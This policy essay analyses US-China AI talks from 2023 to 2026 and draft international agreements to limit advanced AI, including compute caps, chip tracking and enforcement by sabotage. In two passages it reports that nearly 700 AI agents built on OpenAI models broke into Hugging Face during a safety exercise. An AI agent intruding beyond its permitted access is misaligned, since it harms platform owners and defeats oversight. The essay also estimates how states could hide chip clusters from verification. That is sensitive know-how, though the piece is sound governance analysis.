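At a summit in California, Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed to start talks on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI*, 2023). Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), they discussed the risks of AI, how to govern it and how to promote its development. They issued no joint statement and started no joint project (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*).

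In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that the discussion drifted towards politics and trade because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. This is probably only part of the explanation, because Geopolitechs lists officials from China's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator among the participants.

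In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each government already wanted this policy for its own reasons, and that diplomats negotiated only when and where to announce it. The statement concerned the two powers' own weapons and did not restrict other countries. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026.

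### Bessent's protocol

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown weaknesses in software, and that the company would not release the model to the public. Officials feared that criminals or terrorists might use Mythos to disrupt the financial system, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026).

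Trump visited Beijing the following month. On 14 May Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (Malay Mail, 2026). This is the closest either government has come to announcing joint action on AI against outsiders.

Bessent did not explain what the protocol would require. It could require companies to guard their model weights against theft or check who their customers are, and each government could supervise this without much help from the other. Keeping models from non-state actors would also mean stopping developers from publishing the weights of dangerous models, which would demand far more of China than of the United States.

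Bessent also presented the talks as a result of American superiority. According to Lawder, he doubted there would be any talks if China led the race, and he spoke of rolling out American practices and values to the world. Beijing would have had little reason to welcome a protocol presented that way.

Five days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed only that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments. He did not mention a protocol or non-state actors in the remarks reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the May summit does not mention AI. The evidence for the aim was therefore what Bessent had told interviewers.

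### The first dialogue and the September summit

China wanted technical talks rather than political ones, according to Quartz (2026). The two sides held their first dialogue in September, during the eighth round of their trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry announced the dialogue in a single sentence, reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), and did not say what the officials had discussed.

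Holding AI talks within trade negotiations gives them regular meetings and senior attention, since Bessent leads both for the United States. It also makes them vulnerable to trade disputes. China suspended its nuclear talks with Washington in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan, and it could do the same with AI talks after a dispute over chips.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the AI passages from the American list, and Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reproduces more of that list. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) contains the Chinese list.

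| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| **Next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **AI incidents** | A communication channel between the two countries | The same |
| **Terminology** | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Nothing |
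| **Keeping AI from non-state actors** | Nothing | Nothing |
| **Iran** | Can never have a nuclear weapon | Should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons |
| **International waterways** | No country or institution can be allowed to impose tolls | The same |

The difference in terminology matters little. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* quotes China's foreign ministry as saying it "respects the US side's wording", but the ministry kept its own.

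The more important omission from the American list is the aim of keeping AI models from non-state actors. The two governments put demands on outsiders in writing on Iran and on tolls, and on tolls they used almost the same words, but they did not do so on AI. Chinese reluctance cannot fully explain this, because the American list also includes requests that Xi had not accepted, such as Trump's call for arms control talks among the United States, Russia and China. Washington could have listed its aim for AI in the same way.

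Trump's views probably explain more. Before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi called for AI to always remain under human control. Officials may still have discussed misuse by private groups in closed meetings, since the word "risks" is broad enough to cover it.

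### What the incident channel could do

Neither government has explained which incidents would call for a message or what it would contain, as *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted at the time. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. In 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise.

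Triolo thinks each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would include deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

Such a channel could help if a private group used AI to attack one country from the other's territory. The host government could explain that it had not ordered the attack and offer to investigate, which might prevent retaliation against the wrong target. But the group and anyone else who had downloaded the model would still have it.

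### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent described the dialogue's purposes in a speech in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between them and warned against "illusions" about their differences. None of the purposes reported from the speech concerned non-state actors.

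Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, shortly before the meeting with Vladimir Putin that produced the three-power nuclear declaration. They agreed to draw up an action plan for US-China relations as a whole, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account contains no specific safety mechanism.

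The Americans claimed more. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, Trump announced "joint guardrails" and spoke of "moderate regulations for safety purposes". In Shenzhen he had rejected "any form of globalist regulation". These positions are compatible if he wants only Washington and Beijing to write the rules, but he has not described what those rules would be.

Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC on 20 November that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend the 2024 statement beyond nuclear weapons. However, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the meeting includes this position, and Bessent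 did not define a "major" action.

By November, the publicly stated aims had moved from withholding AI from others to limiting how the two powers use it themselves. With nuclear weapons, the superpowers had restrained others before they limited themselves. The aims for AI probably shifted because limits on use were easier to accept. A general promise to involve humans, with no definitions or inspections, requires almost no change from either military, while withholding models would require China to restrict some of its most successful companies.

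In the same interview Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and blamed them for any AI-based attack. This was an exaggeration, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on American models. He also argued that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. In May he had wanted a protocol to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands, but now he seemed to assume that outsiders would have them and that the United States would need better ones.

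It is unclear whether the leaders' conversation counted as the exchange promised for November or whether officials held a separate session. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The main issues left for that meeting are the planned tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which expires in January.

### How much the talks should attempt

MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep the dialogue modest, with technical experts meeting regularly to compare how they test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and how they reduce those risks. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this a "parallel" approach, in which neither side makes its own precautions conditional on the other's. Red lines and limits on releasing models might come later, once the two governments trust each other more.

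Triolo thinks the talks could go further and set red lines on several dangers, including the theft of models and their use by non-state actors. Bessent announced something close to this in May, but MacCarthy and Schonander consider it too much to expect from the next phase.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, has called for agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's. But he told a panel in October that the results of the September summit might be close to the most the two countries can agree to. He said China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes it harder for either side to accept limits.

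The main practical disagreement concerns open-weight models. MacCarthy and Schonander would not use the talks to press China to stop releasing them. Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its companies, and Washington could hardly demand it while promoting open models itself. MacCarthy and Schonander also reject bargains such as offering China better chips in return for limits on release.

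These are good reasons if the priority is to keep the talks going. But talks that avoid the question of releasing models cannot keep them from non-state actors. They could still reduce misuse if joint research produced safeguards that users cannot easily remove, which MacCarthy and Schonander describe as an unsolved problem. A bargain might achieve more. In 1997 China cancelled a nuclear project in Iran in return for access to American technology. But AI models matter much more to China's economy than that project did.

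### What Chinese officials and scholars want

Chinese officials have mostly spoken about safety in general terms. Before the May summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, urged both countries to "check brakes before setting off". *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects his remarks and the views of several scholars, who do not speak for the government.

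Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considers the spread of attack capabilities to non-state actors one of the most pressing risks. She thinks a sweeping agreement is unrealistic and favours narrower work, such as joint exercises and exchanges on testing. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants the United States and China to assess the danger of terrorist misuse, and to extend the 2024 nuclear statement to Britain, France and Russia.

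Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports cooperation on cyberattacks, fraud and other serious dangers, but objects to the most obvious ways of restraining outsiders. She argues that China would not accept a framework that Washington alone defines, and that security should not become an excuse for restricting open-source models. She also opposes a "closed club" of technological powers and wants developing countries to take part.

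The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential think tank, puts more weight on the leading powers, arguing that only China and the United States can bring other countries into an effective framework. The two positions can be reconciled if China and the United States write a first draft that others can change. States without nuclear weapons had the chance to change such a draft in 1967 and won only limited concessions.

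### A shared fear and a competitive market

Both governments worry about terrorists and criminal gangs using AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). A text published by Tsinghua University's security studies centre, CISS, warns that small groups could gain abilities once limited to state laboratories and concludes that neither country would benefit from this.

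In one respect, this shared interest is stronger than the superpowers' interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had reasons to tolerate an Indian bomb, and China helped Pakistan build one, but neither the United States nor China has an obvious reason to want a criminal gang to have an AI model that can attack banks.

The two governments can already act together against private groups. According to the American list of results from September, Chinese police used American information in August 2026 to arrest 21 people accused of making and distributing chemicals for illegal drugs. Each government could also police AI misuse on its own territory. But limiting the spread of AI might require China to give up a legitimate industry, which arresting drug suppliers does not.

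Limits on open-weight models would help keep dangerous AI from spreading to others, but they would hurt Chinese companies much more than American ones. France and West Germany were in a similar position in the 1970s, when they accepted the case for restricting nuclear exports but had export contracts to protect.

The United States and China are also competing for the loyalty of other countries. In July Xi presented China as the leading advocate of open-source AI and promised training for developing nations. That month, 29 countries joined a new AI organisation based in Shanghai. A rival American initiative, Pax Silica, has 35 members, according to Quartz.

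Chip controls add to the rivalry. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Washington announced its November rule on rented chips three days before the leaders met, and that China threatened countermeasures. Each government can reasonably suspect that the other's safety proposals are meant to slow it down.

China may still restrict its models for its own reasons. Quartz reports that Chinese authorities have discussed limiting overseas access to the most capable ones. If they did this while American companies kept their best models closed, outsiders would lose access to both without any agreement. But Beijing could lift such limits whenever it wanted more foreign users, without breaking a promise to Washington.

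Most of the other conditions for successful pressure remain untested, because the two governments have not named an outsider to restrain or a penalty to impose. A serious attack by a private group might change their priorities, much as India's 1974 nuclear test brought the nuclear suppliers together. But if the attackers had used a released model, the two governments could not recall it.

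## Draft AI agreements and how they would treat non-signatories

Researchers have drafted agreements under which the United States and China would promise each other to keep advanced AI from others, though the two countries have made no such promise. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty of fifteen articles with commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI far more capable than people at every mental task could well cause human extinction if companies build it before they know how to control it. Their treaty would therefore stop everyone, including the United States and China, from building it.

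### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

The main rule bans training any new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Some models that anyone can already download used more than this, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times as much. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same compute.

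A developer planning a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit its code and data for review, use only approved methods, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. Because many models above the limit already exist, and some are public, the treaty would also forbid retraining an old model with more than 10²³ FLOP.

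To enforce these limits, governments would have to find the chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Members would have 120 days to locate and register these clusters. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models.

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty. It would act only by consensus, and either member could veto the decisions of the technical body that does the daily work. Inspectors could visit a suspected secret site only if the Council agreed, so each power could block a visit to its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by protecting each power's spying on the other, as earlier arms control treaties protected spying by satellite.

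### What would happen to a country that stayed out

Treaty members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines for making them, to a country outside the treaty. They would also need the technical body's authorisation to sell it any chip made with a 28-nanometre process or better. Manufacturers reached that standard around 2011, so the rule covers the processors in most phones and laptops, and a country that stayed out would risk much more than its AI industry. Scher and colleagues add that members could stop such a country from renting chips or using AI models over the internet.

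If members had credible evidence that the country was working towards superintelligence, they could impose trade sanctions, freeze assets, deny visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. If these measures failed, or if there was no time to try them, any member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. That member would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. The treaty would forbid using such an attack to take territory or change a government, and other members would promise not to retaliate for the attack.

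The draft's definitions make this power broad by presuming that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Read literally, the draft would let a member attack a non-member for training a model about as large as DeepSeek-R1, even if the non-member wanted it for translation. A real treaty would need a much higher threshold for force than for inspections.

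A country leaving this treaty would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Members could still attack it afterwards if it resumed the forbidden work. By contrast, an NPT member can withdraw on three months' notice and keep its civilian reactors.

The draft bases the use of force on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. The members' promise not to retaliate would not bind a non-signatory that they bombed, which would be free to treat the attack as an act of war.

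### Could the two powers bring in nearly everyone?

Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition that included both the United States and China could attract nearly all other states. They cite the two countries' influence and lead in AI, the benefits the two could offer, and the use of sanctions against reluctant states. They also expect governments to join willingly once they understand the danger, but they offer no evidence about how particular countries would respond.

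Most states joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without much pressure, which gives some support to the expectation that most would accept an AI agreement. Most countries today have no company that could train a frontier model, so they would give up little under a ban. The few that do have one depend on American chips. If the United States, China and the other chipmaking countries all refused to supply them, they would have nowhere else to buy. The suppliers would then have more leverage than the superpowers had with uranium.

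NPT membership grew slowly. France and China joined only in 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan never did. The non-proliferation regime could survive these exceptions because one more nuclear state does not end everyone else's security. By Scher and colleagues' reasoning, a single country that built superintelligence would defeat the purpose of their treaty, so having "nearly all" countries join is enough only if the rest lack the chips or the researchers to build it.

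The forecast also assumes that the two powers would maintain pressure for decades, whereas China enforced the toughest sanctions on North Korea for only about two years. Fear of extinction might hold a coalition together better than fear of a North Korean bomb did, but only if both governments felt it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in 2025 neither was worried enough to agree to a halt. They suggest reaching the treaty in stages, starting with joint declarations and secure channels between officials. The incident channel announced in September 2026 resembles one of these early steps, but restraints on outsiders would come much later.

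They say other countries are needed because developers there would otherwise catch up. They estimate that a Chinese company would draw level about six months into an American pause, and that if both powers paused, the next developer would take "a couple of years". The second figure rests on a comparison of how countries' models scored in 2025, and it could be too low or too high. Mistral or a Korean company might take much longer if nobody sold it new chips. But Mistral could start from the best Chinese open-weight model instead of its own, and it already has chips. The 18,000 Nvidia processors it announced for its French centre would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about sixteen hours, even if they were no faster than H100s and ran at half speed. An export ban would come too late to enforce the training limit on developers like these, so the coalition would need their governments' cooperation.

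### How long sixteen chips would take

The limit of 16 H100s is meant to make illegal training impractically slow. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format that the treaty uses to define a chip's capacity. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they run at half their top speed:

16 × 989 trillion × 0.5 = about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second

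10²⁴ ÷ (7.9 × 10¹⁵) = about 126 million seconds, or 4.0 years

An H100 works twice as fast in a less precise 8-bit format, which cuts the time to two years. Scher and colleagues give this figure, and it is the better one for judging the rule because anyone breaking it would choose the faster format. At that speed, the same chips would reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, in about a week.

Two years is a reasonable obstacle today, but it would not last if algorithms kept improving. Past trends suggest that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. The table shows this decline for a model that initially takes 10²⁴ FLOP.

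| Years of further progress | FLOP needed for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s, 8-bit | Time on 16 H100s, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months | 16 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days | 162 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | 54 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days | 18 days |

After a little more than four years, the compute needed to train such a model would fall below 10²² FLOP, and anyone could train one without telling the authorities. To preserve the original two years of protection, the treaty would have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips from 16 to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than a single H100 after three years, when inspectors would be looking for gaming computers.

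These figures are for a fixed level of ability, and a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP today is probably not the main danger. If a dangerous model took 10²⁶ FLOP, sixteen H100s would need 200 years to train it. After just over four years of progress at the same rate, they would need two. The threefold rate is an average from the past. Progress might slow down once the largest companies stopped experimenting, or a single discovery might bring several years' progress at once. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

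Scher and colleagues want their proposed treaty to ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. They admit that banning research is normally a bad idea but see no other way to keep the treaty's limits useful. Members could supervise their own researchers, of whom the leading companies employ roughly 5,000. But a country outside the treaty could invite some of them in and let them work with a modest number of chips and publish their findings, which would make every unmonitored cluster in the world more useful. In the 1990s, the United States and other governments paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills abroad. An AI treaty would probably need a similar scheme, since it would put many of these researchers out of work.

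The limits also do little about models that outsiders already have. The draft concentrates on training because Scher and colleagues did not think the models that existed when they wrote it were dangerous enough for their use to need the same control. They warn that the treaty would need more invasive controls if that changed. Less than a year after the draft, agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, which suggests that a treaty negotiated now would have to cover how people run models as well as how they train them.

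### Two less demanding designs

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement". An international agency would set safety and security rules for training the largest models and check whether each country enforced them. Only countries that passed could import large numbers of the most advanced AI chips. A country that failed could apply again after improving its rules.

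Belfield proposes an agency made up of the United States and the allies that make chips and chipmaking machines. The plan does not rely on China, and he thinks an agency without China is more likely than one with it. Members could start with a register of who owns each chip, then add random audits and security features built into the chips. His restrictions would cover fewer than one in 400,000 of the world's chips, whereas the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would make a non-signatory ask permission to buy ordinary processors.

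The penalty should work for as long as outsiders have to keep buying chips. AI chips go out of date within a few years, so a country cannot stockpile enough for a decade. But a country refused chips could still download Chinese models, and it might buy Chinese chips if China's production grew. The agreement would also give China no reason to hold back.

The closest thing to a trial of Belfield's proposal was the diffusion rule, which the US government wrote alone and dropped after four months. Belfield's version would let allies help write the rules, which might make them more willing to defend the arrangement. He concedes that large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent it, and that critics could call it as unfair as the NPT.

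Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take a third approach in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), combining non-proliferation with deterrence. They argue that if one state came close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually by bombing data centres. Knowing this, each power should hesitate to seek dominance. They call this condition *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The powers would also track chips and guard model weights to keep them from terrorists and other dangerous groups, as they do with the materials for nuclear and chemical weapons.

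| | Halt led by the US and China | Secure Chips Agreement | *Superintelligence Strategy* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who leads** | The United States and China | The United States and chipmaking allies, probably without China | Each power for itself, with some shared interests |
| **What other countries must do** | Stop large training runs and admit inspectors | Enforce certified safety and security rules | Avoid any bid for dominance and keep chips and weights secure |
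| **Penalty for refusing** | No chips, then sanctions, then sabotage or force | No advanced AI chips | Sabotage of projects that rivals find threatening |
| **Limits on the leaders' own AI** | The same as for everyone | The same safety rules, with no halt | Only the fear of sabotage |

Deterrence has the advantage of not requiring anyone to sign an agreement. But outsiders would have little idea what would provoke an attack, since no agreed test shows when a project is close to dominance. A numerical limit such as 10²⁴ FLOP is crude, but a government can tell whether it has crossed it. Deterrence also favours states with strong cyber forces and missiles. A country such as Indonesia could be sabotaged without being able to threaten sabotage in return.

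### What could be detected in a country that refuses inspectors

All three designs depend on knowing who has large numbers of chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how governments could check this. They are fairly optimistic about checking countries that cooperate, where inspectors could count chips, install cameras and rerun part of a declared computation to see whether the results matched. They conclude that verification needs at least some participation from the monitored country, and a country outside the treaty would offer none.

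Outside observers could still find the largest sites. A data centre with 100,000 H100s uses as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can detect its power lines and waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably track sites down to about 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be very hard to find.

Scher and Thiergart are more pessimistic, and think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips if it could obtain that many. Such a cluster draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and around 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity of more than 10 megawatts. Electricity use will also become a weaker signal, because the work chips do per unit of electricity grows about 1.6-fold each year.

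A hidden cluster of 5,000 H100s would make the 16-chip limit irrelevant. On the same assumptions as before, it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two and a half days. A state could also link twenty such sites over long distances. Together, their 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about fifteen days, even if coordination made the work take 30 per cent longer.

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking AI chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centers. Fewer than twenty plants make the most advanced chips, and nearly all are in countries that an agreement would have to include anyway, so inspectors could count what the plants produced and ask where it went without a non-member's permission. But this works much better for new chips than for those already sold. By Epoch AI's estimate, enough chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025 to fill about 130 clusters of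 5,000, and no register records where they are.

Chips that report their own location would help, though in 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought secure versions were at least two years away. Engineers could add a tamper-proof device to older chips sooner, but they would need physical access to each one, and a non-member that had stockpiled chips beforehand could refuse it.

That leaves informants, intercepted messages and spies. Scher and colleagues propose offering asylum to people who report secret projects. The nuclear record suggests this could be valuable, since an informant exposed Taiwan's renewed weapons work in 1988. But finding such an informant is a matter of luck, so the coalition could have good evidence about one country and almost none about its neighbour.

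### Who would have a say

Middle powers have good reason to dislike the proposed Executive Council. The United States and China could amend the treaty by agreeing between themselves, while the other members could only submit recommendations and attend a review conference every three years. The NPT gives its members more say over amendments, which need the support of a majority and bind only the members that ratify them. Other members would also have to show their training code and data to American and Chinese inspectors. The technical body would pass all its information to both governments, so a French or Korean company could reasonably fear for its trade secrets.

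Governments have objected to milder constraints than these drafts would place on non-signatories. In January 2026, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney urged middle powers to act together and said Canada was working with other democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies. The New Indian Express and the Chinese scholar Cai Cuihong have raised similar concerns.

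Scher and colleagues answer that the arrangement reflects where power lies, and that a small council can act quickly. They leave room for more members, including states with "specific leverage over AI development". The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would qualify, because a coalition could not control chip production without them. They would be wise to insist on seats before signing. But each new member would bring another veto, which would slow the Council in an emergency. Taiwan would need a separate arrangement, perhaps like the one under which it admits nuclear inspectors without belonging to the NPT.

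The treaty would require the United States and China to stop large training runs along with everyone else, and the United States would give up its lead. The NPT, by contrast, let five states keep their nuclear weapons. India should therefore find this treaty easier to accept than the NPT, which it rejected in 1968. The terms would still be unequal, because American and Chinese companies own most of the best existing models and could go on selling access to them while nobody else was allowed to build a rival model.

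The two powers might come to like this position. They would decide together when it was safe to lift the ban, which large training runs deserved an exception, and which countries could buy chipmaking machines. Each could veto changes that favoured the other, but would have little reason to veto changes that favoured both. A related worry is that the treaty would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that the present race is worse because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They may be right, but this is an argument for having a treaty, which could still include better safeguards against its own leaders.

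The NPT's members had to decide after 25 years how long to extend it. An AI treaty could similarly expire after ten years unless most members outside the Council voted to continue it. But a vote might end the halt before anyone had solved the safety problem, which is presumably why the draft has no expiry date. Giving those members a vote on exceptions to the ban would be less risky.

### The risk of war

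Scher and colleagues cite past examples of enforcement such as the cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the June 2025 strikes on Iran and the American bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither country had nuclear weapons. If the United States and China led an AI treaty, any of the seven other nuclear-armed states might not join, and bombing a data centre in Russia or India could start a war far worse than most of the harms AI has caused so far. The threat of force would therefore be most believable against weaker states, which are also the least likely to build superintelligence.

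The speed of AI training makes the problem worse. A country needs years to build an enrichment plant and produce material for a bomb, so its opponents have time to argue about the evidence. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day. To stop a training run by force, a coalition would usually have to attack before the run began, based on what it thought the chips were for. That would be hard to judge, because a data centre preparing to train a forbidden model looks much like one serving customers. American analysts in 1963 wrongly identified the main source of material for China's first bomb, even though they were looking at a large factory.

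An attack might also fail to remove the danger, since the developers could have copied the weights elsewhere. It would very likely end any chance of inspections, as happened in Iran.

Scher and colleagues respond that states already attack programmes they consider intolerable, whether or not a treaty permits it. They argue that written rules could make such attacks rarer by specifying in advance what would provoke one, requiring other measures first and limiting the targets. But under the draft, the Executive Council would judge only afterwards whether an attack had been justified, and it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Having a panel of other members judge the attack, or requiring both powers to approve it beforehand, would restrain them more. Joint approval would also reduce the danger that one of them used the treaty as an excuse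 to bomb the other's friends.

### What poorer countries would lose

Most poorer countries would give up little at first by joining. Few have many clusters above the 16-chip limit, and they could keep using existing models, buying chips and developing AI for particular purposes such as medical diagnosis. They would also share in the protection if the danger is as great as Scher and colleagues believe.

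The larger loss would come later, and would depend on what future models could have done. A country with few doctors or teachers might gain a great deal from better general-purpose AI, which a ban lasting decades would deny it. The research rules would also severely restrict universities that hope to do more with fewer chips, because the treaty forbids research into making training cheaper. A poor country that stayed out would be worse off still, since it could lose access to ordinary processors even though it was never going to develop the restricted technology.

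None of the draft's fifteen articles obliges the leading powers to help the others. The preamble mentions preserving access to the benefits of AI, and the plan for reaching the treaty in stages mentions pooled resources. Belfield goes further, proposing an agency that would spread benefits as well as check safety. Article IV of the NPT made a similar promise but didn't specify an amount. With a fixed yearly allotment of computing time, poorer members could check whether they had received what they were promised and complain if they hadn't.
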